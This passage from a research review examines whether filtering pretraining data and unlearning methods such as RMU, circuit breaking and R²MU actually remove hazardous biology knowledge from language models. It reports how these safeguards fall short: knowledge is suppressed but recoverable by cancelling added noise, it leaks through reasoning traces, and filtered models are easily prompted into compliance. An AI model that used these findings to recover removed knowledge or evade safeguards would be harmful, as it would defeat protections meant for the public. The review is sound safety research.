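Newer tests are designed to reduce the role of memory. For the troubleshooting part of *LABBench2* (2026), experts take a working procedure and introduce an error, such as a wrong temperature, that would clearly ruin the result. The model receives the altered procedure and a description of the failure, and has to find the error. Some of the procedures are unpublished, so the model can't compare them with a memorised version, though it still needs to know roughly what temperature is normal.

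*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests planning by running a model's proposed DNA assembly through a simulator, which stops at the first error that would block the work. Its designers caution that the simulator can't capture all the variation in materials and handling, and that they haven't measured whether the models improve results in the lab. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

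Such precautions are worthwhile because recall is easily mistaken for reasoning. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang tested whether a Claude Mythos model could work out the shapes of proteins as a human expert would. Ouyang checked its reasoning for signs of memorisation and concluded that it was remembering. Protein folding is very different from laboratory troubleshooting, but the same doubt applies to any test whose answers may be in the training data.

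### The missing comparison

These trials compare people who had a model with people who didn't. None of them compares an ordinary model with a filtered or unlearned version of it. Any uplift they find is therefore the combined effect of the model's knowledge and its reasoning, and looking at which tasks went well can't separate the two. As the *k* × *r* example in the previous section shows, when knowledge and reasoning multiply, part of the uplift can't be attributed to either one alone.

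Tests of the model alone also lack this comparison. The closest case is OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which did well on the Gryphon Scientific questions even though OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of their pretraining data. This shows that a filtered model can still be good at troubleshooting. But OpenAI published no score for the same model trained on unfiltered data, so filtering may have lowered the score a lot or not at all.

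The decisive experiment would compare two models that differ only in whether their developer filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. Both would receive the same reasoning training, because filtering might have a smaller or larger effect on a model that reasons well. Both would then take a corrected recall test, a test of troubleshooting in virology, and a test of troubleshooting in harmless biology. Comparing their scores on each test would show whether filtering had weakened recall, troubleshooting in virology, or troubleshooting in biology generally.

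| What the filter removes | Recall of hazardous facts | Troubleshooting in virology | Troubleshooting in harmless biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that troubleshooting doesn't need | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Facts that troubleshooting does need | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
| Facts and general skill | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Critics of filtering predict the pattern in the top row. The middle row would refute premise 2 for virology, and the bottom row would refute premise 3. The comparison would work only if both models were fairly capable. Most filtered models built for research are small, and a small model may fail a hard troubleshooting test whatever data its developer removed.

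A trial with people would need three groups: one with only the internet, one with the filtered model as well, and one with the full model. The share of uplift that filtering removes is then

(*S*<sub>full</sub> − *S*<sub>filtered</sub>) / (*S*<sub>full</sub> − *S*<sub>internet</sub>),

where *S* is each group's success rate. This is the quantity that the worked example put at anywhere from 7% to 86%, depending on invented inputs.

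Such a trial would have to be much larger than Active Site's if it used the same measure of success. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% requires about 320 people in each group, or nearly a thousand across three groups. The difference between the filtered and full models would presumably be smaller, and so harder to detect.

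Two design changes would make the trial more sensitive. The Los Alamos researchers recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one, so that every participant contributes data on every step. They also suggest planting problems that are hard to diagnose without AI, such as mislabelled samples or missing ingredients. If people with the filtered model solved these problems as often as people with the full model, but did worse at steps that depend on specialised facts, that would be direct evidence that filtering doesn't reduce a model's help with troubleshooting.

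## What filtering removes from a model

None of the trials in the previous section compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one, but several teams have trained such pairs and tested each model on its own. The models in a pair differ only in their training text, so a large gap between their scores must come from the filter. Most of the tests measure recall, so they are good evidence about whether filtering removes facts but weaker evidence about premises 2 and 3, which hold that troubleshooting is a general skill and that it survives removal.

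### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

O'Brien and colleagues began with 24,453 scientific papers on the subjects that WMDP-Bio covers, including papers its designers had used to write the questions. They used a language model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to search about 15,000 of them for technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text, and then to check whether each term was related to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.

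The filter first searches each document for these terms. Documents containing fewer than two of them stay in the training data without further review, as about 92% of the pretraining documents did. This search takes so little computation that it needs no specialised chips.

The second step is a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples to estimate the probability that a passage contains the unwanted knowledge. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers. Because the same knowledge can appear in other kinds of text, the researchers had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. They set the threshold at about 1%, so even a low probability is enough for the classifier to discard a document.

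They combined these steps in two main ways. The strong filter used only the word list and discarded every document with two listed terms. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the documents in the annealing stage, a final stretch of pretraining on better and more scientific text. The weak filter treated the pretraining documents the same way, but in the annealing stage it kept documents caught by the word list if the classifier cleared them, so it removed 5.0% of the documents there.

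The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For the filtered models, it repeated a little of the remaining text to make up for what the filter had removed. Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

All these filters discard a lot of harmless text. In a test on labelled documents that included web pages, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, but 56% of what it flagged was harmless. Even the weak filter threw out a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about how to stop people copying code.

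### What the filtered models no longer knew

The table gives the main results. Chance is 25% on WMDP-Bio and on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, easily guessed questions removed | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze version | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
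| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (picking a sensible continuation) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

The measured loss of knowledge from filtering depends on the test format. In the cloze version, where the model doesn't see the options together, the strong filter reduced the score to chance. In the multiple-choice versions, roughly half of the margin over chance remained.

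Some of that remainder may be real knowledge from documents that the filter missed. Some is probably test-taking skill, which the corrected question set reduces but may not eliminate. A failed experiment supports this second explanation. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false text about biological threats to the annealing data to confuse the filtered models further, but training on it often raised the models' scores. False text can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that it made the models more familiar with the vocabulary and therefore better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

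The cloze result is thus probably the better guide to what the models knew, but it is limited because the ability the filter eliminated was small to begin with. The unfiltered model beat chance by only 11 points on this version, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much better-trained model of similar size, scored 46%.

The filtered models might also have scored badly because filtering had left them with less practice on exam questions. To check, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points and the gap between them hardly changed, so the filtered models more likely scored badly because they lacked the knowledge being tested.

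On the general tests, the weak filter did no measurable harm, and the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The weakly filtered model's seven-point gain on LAMBADA is not strong evidence of improvement, because elsewhere the same paper reports a score of 51.9% for the unfiltered model on that test. Gains or losses of a few points between these models may mean little.

O'Brien and colleagues concluded from these results that developers should worry more about filtering too little than about filtering too much. That is reasonable for the abilities they measured. But when they reported biology separately, they used only the high school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those overlap with WMDP-Bio, so the comparison would not show any loss of ordinary virology knowledge.

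### Anthropic's smaller reduction

Anthropic ran a similar experiment at about the same time. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They compared several ways of recognising it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written instructions, did best on their test documents but would have cost too much to run on a whole pretraining dataset. So they chose a much smaller model they had fine-tuned for the task, which did nearly as well.

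Chen and colleagues also combined the two, and the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on the hazardous questions. They suggest that the test documents, which language models had written, may not have resembled real pretraining text. So a classifier's accuracy on a clean test set is a poor guide to how well it will work as a filter.

With the chosen filter, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers describe this as a 33% reduction, which is correct for accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. That margin fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. By the guessing formula given earlier, the model went from knowing about 12% of the answers to knowing about 8%.

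The researchers report a margin of ±0.4 points for each score. If that margin is a standard error and the two errors are independent, the true reduction could plausibly be between 22% and 44%.

The study found that filtering caused no significant loss on MMLU, on its chemistry and biology questions, or in predicting ordinary prose and computer code. Results in mathematics were too noisy to interpret. Stricter thresholds removed more hazardous knowledge, but an overly strict one also removed harmless knowledge, mainly of ordinary chemistry and biology.

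O'Brien and colleagues report a fall of 13 points on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, compared with Anthropic's 3 points. Most of the difference arises because O'Brien's unfiltered model started further above chance. It scored 27.8 points above chance and the strongly filtered model scored 14.9 points above, a reduction of 46%, compared with Anthropic's 33%.

Several things could explain the rest. O'Brien's word list came from the same collection of papers as the exam questions, so the filter matched the test unusually well. Anthropic's filter had a wider target, and Anthropic doesn't report how much text it removed. If it removed much less than 8%, a smaller effect would be unsurprising. Anthropic also didn't correct for questions that a model can answer without knowing any biology. Models can still answer those questions after filtering, and those correct answers make up a larger share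 of the score when a model knows little.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review, concludes that filtering may be sensitive to implementation details, and adds that developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered. How closely the filter matches the test seems to be the most important of these details. A developer worried about real weapons has no list of the exact papers that matter, so its results will probably be less clear-cut than O'Brien's.

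### Filtering words instead of documents

Both teams kept or discarded whole documents, which is wasteful because documents often mix hazardous and harmless passages. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, defining it to include symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology but not public health or psychology.

Filtering individual tokens might help because document filtering misses some medical text and removes other text the model could have kept. In the paper's data, about 77% of the documents contained some medical tokens, but the document classifier labelled only 18% of the documents as medical. Only half of the tokens in those documents were medical by the token-level labels.

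Labelling tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford derived the labels from the internal activity of another language model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Claude models described each feature and picked out the medical ones, about 600 of which passed a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features even weakly, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

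Running Gemma over the entire training set would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used it to label a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on those labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because "virus" in a paragraph about computers is not a medical term.

They then tried two ways of filtering the labelled tokens:

- **Loss masking** leaves the medical words in the text but skips them when adjusting the weights. The model reads them as context and never practises predicting them.
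- **Removal** also replaces each medical word with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. The surrounding text becomes less coherent.

Rathi and Radford trained a series of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. After further training to answer questions, the largest models scored near chance on two medical exams if their data had been filtered. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. Claude graded the models' open-ended answers to common health questions, and rated the token-filtered models at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered one. For example, one token-filtered model's answer about how to tell a cold from Covid said that a cold involves a lack of heat.

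### Effective compute slowdown

Exam scores don't work well for comparing models of very different sizes, because small models do badly whatever they were trained on. So Rathi and Radford measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts a piece of text, and converted it into an amount of computation.

The conversion works as follows. Train unfiltered models with increasing amounts of computation, and plot their loss on medical text. Then train a filtered model with an amount of computation *C*<sub>f</sub>, note its loss on the same text, and read off the plot the smaller amount, *C*<sub>b</sub>, with which an unfiltered model reaches that loss. The effective compute slowdown is

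*S* = *C*<sub>f</sub> / *C*<sub>b</sub>.

At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30, and token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000. An unfiltered model could thus predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model after less than one seven-thousandth of the training computation. The slowdown compares computation, so it doesn't mean that the filtered model knew 7,000 times less medicine. When developers scale a model and its training text together, as Rathi and Radford did, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 then corresponds to an unfiltered model about 84 times smaller, with some 22 million parameters, and a slowdown of 30 corresponds to one with about 330 million.

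Twenty-two million is below the smallest model in the series, so the larger figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered trend line past the measured points. The exact number is less certain than the ranking of the two methods, which was the same at every size.

The slowdown also grew with size for both methods. Loss in these experiments follows a power law: for unfiltered models it is *aC*<sup>−α</sup>, and for filtered ones *bC*<sup>−β</sup>, where *C* is the training computation. On medical text, β was smaller than α, so filtered models improved more slowly as they grew. Setting the two losses equal gives

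*S* = (*b*/*a*)<sup>1/α</sup> × *C*<sub>f</sub><sup>1 − β/α</sup>,

which rises with *C*<sub>f</sub> whenever β is less than α.

Filtering had to be done well throughout training to be effective. Randomly corrupting even a few of the labels made the filter much less effective, although a stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier, with some loss of performance on other subjects. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so a developer can't expect to get most of the benefit by filtering only the later stages.

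### What the trend implies for larger models

The growing slowdown is the evidence against premise 4 mentioned earlier: larger models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts instead of filling the gaps.

However, a filtered model can fall further behind unfiltered models as training computation grows and still know more than it did. Suppose, for illustration, that β is half of α. Multiplying the training computation by 100 then makes the slowdown ten times larger, but the filtered model also matches an unfiltered model trained with ten times as much computation as the one it matched before. Whether the model knows enough to help an attacker depends on its absolute knowledge, which the slowdown doesn't measure.

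The trend may also not hold for larger models. Rathi and Radford suggest that the effect could reverse in sufficiently capable models, which might learn a dangerous ability from a few examples that slipped through the filter or appeared in a prompt. They call for tests on models with more than seven billion parameters. O'Brien's models are roughly that size and also lost knowledge, but the team trained only one size and so couldn't measure a trend. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as unsolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved, and how this changes with scale.

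None of the filtered models in these three studies had reasoning training, which adds a further uncertainty. Loss on medical text measures how well a model predicts the next word immediately, but a reasoning model can write for pages before answering, recalling relevant facts and checking them against each other. As described earlier, reasoning training seems to help models recall facts they already hold, so a reasoning model might have more usable knowledge after filtering than its loss suggests.

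Rathi and Radford see an advantage for defenders when a filtered model has to work out hazardous biology from basic principles. The model will write about it at length, giving the developer's monitoring software much more text in which to detect what the user wants. This helps only if the developer can read the reasoning trace, which isn't possible when an open-weight model runs on someone else's computer.

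### Precise facts and diffuse traits

Filtering has worked less well for toxic and otherwise harmful text. Two other teams removed such text from pretraining data and found that, after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. They suggested that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it.

O'Brien and colleagues propose a distinction that would reconcile those findings with their own. Scientific and engineering facts are precise, and a model learns each one from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. Toxicity and a willingness to comply with harmful requests are general tendencies that require no exact information, and a model can pick them up from almost anywhere.

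To test this, the researchers used a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models from one of the other teams, one trained on data filtered to remove harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the unfiltered one to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to sway with a prompt full of examples of compliance. This fits the conjecture, but the researchers tested only one pair of small models and warn against generalising from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly states that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

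The conjecture combines how exact the knowledge is with how few documents contain it, but these two properties needn't go together. Medical knowledge is exact but widespread, since more than three quarters of Rathi and Radford's documents contained at least one medical token. Filtering still worked because the classifier could recognise medical text. Toxic text can't be recognised in the same way, because the words in an insult also appear in polite sentences.

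Whether filtering can remove an ability seems to depend largely on whether the text that teaches it is recognisable. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds text *about* medicine, which is only a proxy for text that makes a model *better at* medicine. Some influential passages may contain no medical knowledge, and the classifier would let them through.

### Which side troubleshooting falls on

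Only part of troubleshooting, the general method, is a diffuse trait. A model can learn it from repair manuals, programming forums and school science, which no biology filter would flag as relevant. Premises 2 and 3 are very probably true of the general method.

Filtering ought to remove a virologist's knowledge of how particular experiments fail, because that knowledge consists largely of precise facts reported in documents that are recognisably about virology. A model may still keep the documented fixes for common laboratory problems, depending on how broadly the developer filters.

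Rathi and Radford's experiment offers some evidence on the specialised part, because diagnosing a patient is a kind of troubleshooting. One of their medical exams, MedQA-USMLE, has questions modelled on the United States medical licensing exam, which typically describe a patient and ask what is wrong or what to do next. The researchers treat it as a test of both reasoning and knowledge. The filtered models scored near chance on it and far below the unfiltered model, while their scores in non-medical science held up. If medical diagnosis were mainly a general skill, removing medical text shouldn't have lowered the exam scores so much.

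This counts against premise 2, but less than it may seem. The filter removed all of medicine, whereas a filter for biological weapons would remove a much smaller part of biology and leave related knowledge that a model could reason from. A model with 1.8 billion parameters also has little general skill to make up for the missing knowledge. A large reasoning model without medical training might still eliminate some wrong answers.

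The documents that O'Brien's filters removed suggest that premise 3 may fail for laboratory work too. A published sample of the word list includes a standard liquid for growing cells, a common enzyme for copying DNA and a commercial kit for extracting it. Many harmless papers use such terms in their methods sections, and the strong filter discards any document that contains two terms from the list. The weak filter discarded at least one scientific forum question about an ordinary laboratory artefact, in which two cells are mistaken for one. Filters this broad probably remove much practical advice about experiments, whether or not it is hazardous.

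Nobody has measured how filtering affects troubleshooting. The general tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cover common sense, reading and textbook knowledge, so a model could lose much of the practical laboratory knowledge needed to help someone whose experiment had failed without its scores changing. Anthropic's tests don't cover that knowledge either, and mathematics, the test most like multi-step reasoning, gave the noisiest results. The finding of no measured loss therefore supports premise 3 for everyday reasoning but provides almost no evidence about it for laboratory work.

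The models were also unsuited to the question. O'Brien's models hadn't been through instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, so they couldn't hold a conversation about a failed experiment. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model scored above 50% on WMDP-Bio, and spent the rest of their budget on additional filtered versions.

They have published the models, however, so other researchers could extend the comparison with little extra work. WMDP-Bio sorts its questions into six topics, one of which includes practical know-how. Scoring each topic separately would show whether filtering had removed that kind of knowledge as thoroughly as the rest. The models score about 45% on MMLU, though, so they are probably too weak for the fuller comparison proposed in the previous section.

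## What unlearning removes, and what reasoning models still reveal

Researchers who study filtering have to train each filtered model from scratch, so their models are small and have had no reasoning training. Unlearning starts from a finished model, so testing it on models that reason takes much less compute. Researchers can use these tests to check whether removal leaves general skill intact (premise 3) and whether reasoning brings back facts that a developer meant to remove (part of premise 4).

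### Unlearning as an optimisation

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a model on two collections of text. The forget set represents the forget domain, and the retain set represents what the model should keep. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, write the general problem as

minimise ℓ<sub>f</sub>(θ; D<sub>f</sub>) + γ ℓ<sub>r</sub>(θ; D<sub>r</sub>),

where θ stands for the model's weights, D<sub>f</sub> for the forget set and D<sub>r</sub> for the retain set. The forget loss ℓ<sub>f</sub> falls as the model gets worse at handling the forget set. The retain loss ℓ<sub>r</sub> falls as the model stays closer to its original behaviour on the retain set. The number γ sets how much forgetting the developer will give up to avoid damage. If γ is zero, ruining the whole model is a perfectly good solution. If γ is very large, the best solution is to change almost nothing.

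One simple forget loss, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training so that the model gets steadily worse at predicting the forget set. Barez and colleagues note that it tends to destroy unrelated knowledge as well. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as bad answers and trains the model to avoid writing them. Both methods work on the model's output, whereas representation misdirection and circuit breaking work on its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

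### Scrambling the activations

Li and colleagues published representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) together with WMDP. Its two losses are

ℓ<sub>f</sub> = average of ‖M<sub>θ</sub>(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set,

ℓ<sub>r</sub> = average of ‖M<sub>θ</sub>(x) − M<sub>0</sub>(x)‖² over the retain set.

M<sub>θ</sub>(x) is the model's activations at one chosen layer on the text x, and M<sub>0</sub>(x) is the original model's activations there. The vector u points in a random direction that the developer picks once and keeps, and c is a number that makes the target large. Training therefore pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector and keeps the activations on other text where they were. Li and colleagues found that later layers have difficulty processing such large activations.

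For biology, the forget set was the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions, but not the questions themselves. The retain set was text from Wikipedia. The team had also collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but RMU worked better with unrelated text, because training on papers close to the forget set partly restored the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. Using Wikipedia probably explains much of the damage to introductory virology described earlier, since it did little to preserve that knowledge.

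RMU lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B from 63.7% to 31.2%. Two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, fell from about 75% to 30.7% and 34.0%, respectively. All three lost only one or two points on MMLU. Three older methods tried on Zephyr-7B left its WMDP-Bio score at 44% or higher and lowered its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points. Newer methods have improved on RMU a little. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) lowered two models' WMDP scores more than RMU did and kept their MMLU scores slightly higher, though still below those of the original models.

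Circuit breaking, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, replaces the random target. RMU needs careful tuning of c, and there is no particular reason to send the activations in one random direction instead of another. Zou and colleagues only require them to stop pointing where they used to point:

ℓ<sub>f</sub> = max(0, cos(M<sub>θ</sub>(x), M<sub>0</sub>(x))).

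The cosine is 1 when the new and old activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training drives it down to 0, and the maximum keeps it from going lower. A retain loss much like RMU's limits changes to the activations on other text, and its weight grows as training proceeds.

Circuit breaking also uses a different forget set, made up of harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them. The training therefore targets what the model is writing, however the user asked for it. In principle, this could interfere with an answer based on hazardous text that the user supplied, which data filtering can't do.

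### Suppression and deletion

A low WMDP score may mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model can't express it. Li and colleagues themselves wrote that RMU, which changes only three layers, perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than it unlearns it. To show that the knowledge was gone, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answer from the unlearned model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, but they would also fail if noise were masking knowledge that was still there.

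An informal research note from 2024, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, tested this second possibility on Zephyr-7B. When the unlearned model read a hazardous question, its activations became much larger at the layer RMU targets, and it wrote gibberish. The researchers then cancelled most of the noise RMU had added. The model wrote fluently again and regained about 71% of the performance it had lost on WMDP-Bio, which would put its score at roughly 54%. Because the recovery was only partial and some of the fluent answers were wrong, RMU seems to have done some deeper damage too. In a reply, one of WMDP's creators was unsure whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust kind of refusal.

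A WMDP score can be suspiciously low. O'Brien's filtered models still scored about 40% on the full set of questions, probably in part through test-taking skill. The models that Li and colleagues treated with RMU scored 31% to 34%, although they started with higher scores than O'Brien's unfiltered model. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that RMU stops a model from processing the questions properly, which is different from removing its knowledge.

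Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make this point in general terms. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that match the gold standard of retraining without the forget set, within a stated tolerance. A lower score isn't always closer to that standard, because the retrained model might answer some of the questions correctly. By their definition, NPO suppresses outputs, RMU and circuit breaking obscure internal representations, and WMDP measures suppression. Filtering experiments supply the reference model this definition requires, but unlearning experiments on WMDP usually don't have one.

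Tests on other subjects also tend to find that unlearning suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model answered questions on the books roughly as well as the original did, and its activations held a similar amount of information about them, yet it had lost some knowledge of related subjects. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) measured how much individual neurons raise or lower the probability of a forgotten answer. Unlearning mostly strengthened the neurons that lower it and did less to weaken those that raise it. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), concludes that no existing method reliably matches retraining without the data.

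Such findings call for caution. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that some tests for hidden knowledge give the model a good deal of new information, so the model may learn the answer during the test. The paper concludes that current tests may both overstate and understate how well unlearning works. This criticism applies mostly to tests that train the model further, and less to the RMU note, which taught the model no biology.

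Suppression may be enough for a closed model, and Yoon and colleagues accept that many applications only need a model to withhold certain content. But the difference between suppressing knowledge and removing it matters for troubleshooting. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned from someone else's worked mathematics solutions. Unlearning might stop it from reproducing the solutions but leave it better at mathematics than if it had never seen them. They call this a derived capability, and point out that a model retrained without the solutions would lose it. Similarly, unlearning might stop a model from reciting virology papers but leave the skill it gained by learning from them how experiments tend to fail, whereas filtering out the papers would remove both.

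### Facts in the reasoning trace

The experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues suggested that reasoning training can help a model recall facts it already holds. If unlearning only suppresses facts, a reasoning model might therefore bring them back while it thinks. Wang and colleagues tested this on two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models (8 billion and 14 billion parameters) trained to imitate its reasoning.

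By the usual measure, RMU worked well on both. The share of correct final answers on WMDP fell from 61.8% to 30.7% in the smaller model and from 75.7% to 30.6% in the larger one. Wang and colleagues then had another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, sort the reasoning traces into four groups:

- The trace is irrelevant to the question.
- It adds facts or inferences that bear on the question.
- It correctly rules out a wrong option.
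- It supports or points to the right answer.

They counted everything outside the first group as a leak. RMU reduced the share of traces that leaked from 72.5% to 19.7% in the smaller model and from 86.5% to 31.2% in the larger one.

The leaks are a problem because anyone running an open-weight model can read its trace, but they did little to help the models answer correctly. By the guessing formula, the final score of 30.7% corresponds to knowing about 8% of the answers, even after reasoning. The 19.7% may overstate how much hazardous knowledge was left, because the second group covers any relevant fact, including ordinary biology that the developer would want the model to keep. A model that had never read the hazardous papers would presumably leak a little by this measure too, and Wang and colleagues had no such model for comparison.

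Wang and colleagues tried two simple fixes. One made the model begin with an empty trace, and the other penalised words such as "wait" and "but", which reasoning models use when they reconsider something. Neither helped much, and 18.9% of the smaller model's traces still leaked with the first fix and 19.6% with the second. They suggest that the empty trace failed because biology questions often don't need extensive reasoning, so starting with an empty trace gives little control over what the model writes. If that is right, the model probably recalled most of what it leaked, and the experiment provides little evidence about troubleshooting.

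Studies of other subjects have found the same pattern. *R-TOFU* (2025), a benchmark in which reasoning models are made to forget facts about invented authors, found knowledge in the models' reasoning traces that tests of the final answer missed. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tried six unlearning methods on three models and found that forgotten facts can reappear when a question takes several steps to answer.

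*ShadowBench* (2026) tested whether a model could forget Elon Musk. After one pass of unlearning, its direct answers no longer resembled the correct ones. Its reasoning still identified Musk almost every time, and stopped only when further unlearning had ruined the model in general. The researchers also told a reasoning model not to mention the subject's name while thinking about 50 questions it had previously answered correctly. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 63%, so writing the name down had helped it find the answer.

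### Damage to reasoning

RMU also made the larger DeepSeek model worse at reasoning. Its score fell from 53% to 33% on AIME 2024 (a difficult mathematics competition), from 94% to 73% on MATH-500 (a broader set of mathematics problems), and from 50% to 41% on GPQA Diamond (part of the GPQA science test). The smaller model lost much less, and its MATH-500 score didn't fall at all. After NPO, the larger model scored zero on all three tests.

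Premise 3 is therefore not a safe assumption about unlearning, although narrow filters did no measurable harm to general skill. The filtering result offers developers little reassurance, because a model that can no longer do mathematics has lost its value to all users, the vast majority of whom have no interest in weapons.

Wang and colleagues designed a new method, R²MU, to clean up the traces without this damage. It minimises

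ℓ<sub>RMU</sub> + α ℓ<sub>unthink</sub> + β ℓ<sub>CoT</sub>,

where the first term is the whole of ordinary RMU. For the second term, they cut each document in the forget set into segments and prompted the model to reason about each one. They then applied RMU's forget loss to the resulting traces, pushing the activations on the model's own reasoning about hazardous text towards the random vector. The third term protects reasoning in general. It uses worked solutions to mathematics problems and keeps the activations on them close to the original model's.

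The table shows what each part contributed, in percentages. Low figures in the first two columns indicate successful unlearning, and high figures in the other columns indicate skill or knowledge that the model kept.

| Model and method | Leaking traces | Correct WMDP answers | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 72.5 | 61.8 | 33.3 | 86.0 | 38.9 | 53.0 |
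| 8B, RMU | 19.7 | 30.7 | 26.0 | 86.4 | 36.0 | 46.0 |
| 8B, R²MU without mathematics | 1.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| 8B, full R²MU | 1.0 | 30.9 | 33.3 | 84.2 | 40.4 | 46.4 |
| 14B, original | 86.5 | 75.7 | 53.3 | 93.8 | 50.0 | 73.4 |
| 14B, RMU | 31.2 | 30.6 | 33.3 | 72.9 | 40.5 | 68.2 |
| 14B, R²MU without mathematics | 0.8 | 31.0 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 68.2 |
| 14B, full R²MU | 0.0 | 30.7 | 50.0 | 91.0 | 48.0 | 68.4 |

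Applying unlearning to the reasoning traces nearly eliminated the leaks, but without the mathematics term it destroyed the smaller model's reasoning ability and most of the larger one's. Adding the term restored nearly all of it. Wang and colleagues found that raising the weight α too far hurt mathematics performance, while raising the weight β from 0.25 to 1 increased the smaller model's MATH-500 score from 40% to 84%.

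When the smaller model's reasoning scores rose from zero to about their original level, its MMLU score changed by less than one point. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge can evidently fail to detect a total collapse of reasoning. Researchers have relied heavily on MMLU to show that filtering and unlearning do not damage models, but an unchanged score is weak evidence that a model can still plan or troubleshoot.

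R²MU also didn't recover the general knowledge lost with RMU. The smaller model still scored nearly seven points below the original on MMLU. The mathematics term seems to protect reasoning that resembles mathematics, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the models could still reason about a biology experiment. They also didn't test whether the unlearning would withstand attacks or further training, which often restores the removed knowledge.

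### What R²MU does to other text

In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) examined what a model writes after R²MU, using the fictional authors in the R-TOFU benchmark instead of biology. When they asked about authors the model was meant to forget, its reasoning broke down on 95% to 100% of prompts. The model typically repeated meaningless fragments and never reached an answer.

Wang and colleagues' measure wouldn't detect this, because their first group of traces includes irrelevant content, so gibberish would count as successful forgetting. Gibberish might be acceptable if only would-be attackers saw it, but R²MU also reduced the quality of answers about general facts and about authors the model should have remembered. The quality score was 0.79 for the original model and between 0.55 and 0.59 for models treated with R²MU. These results are compatible with R²MU's good mathematics scores, since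 it specifically trains the model to keep mathematics.

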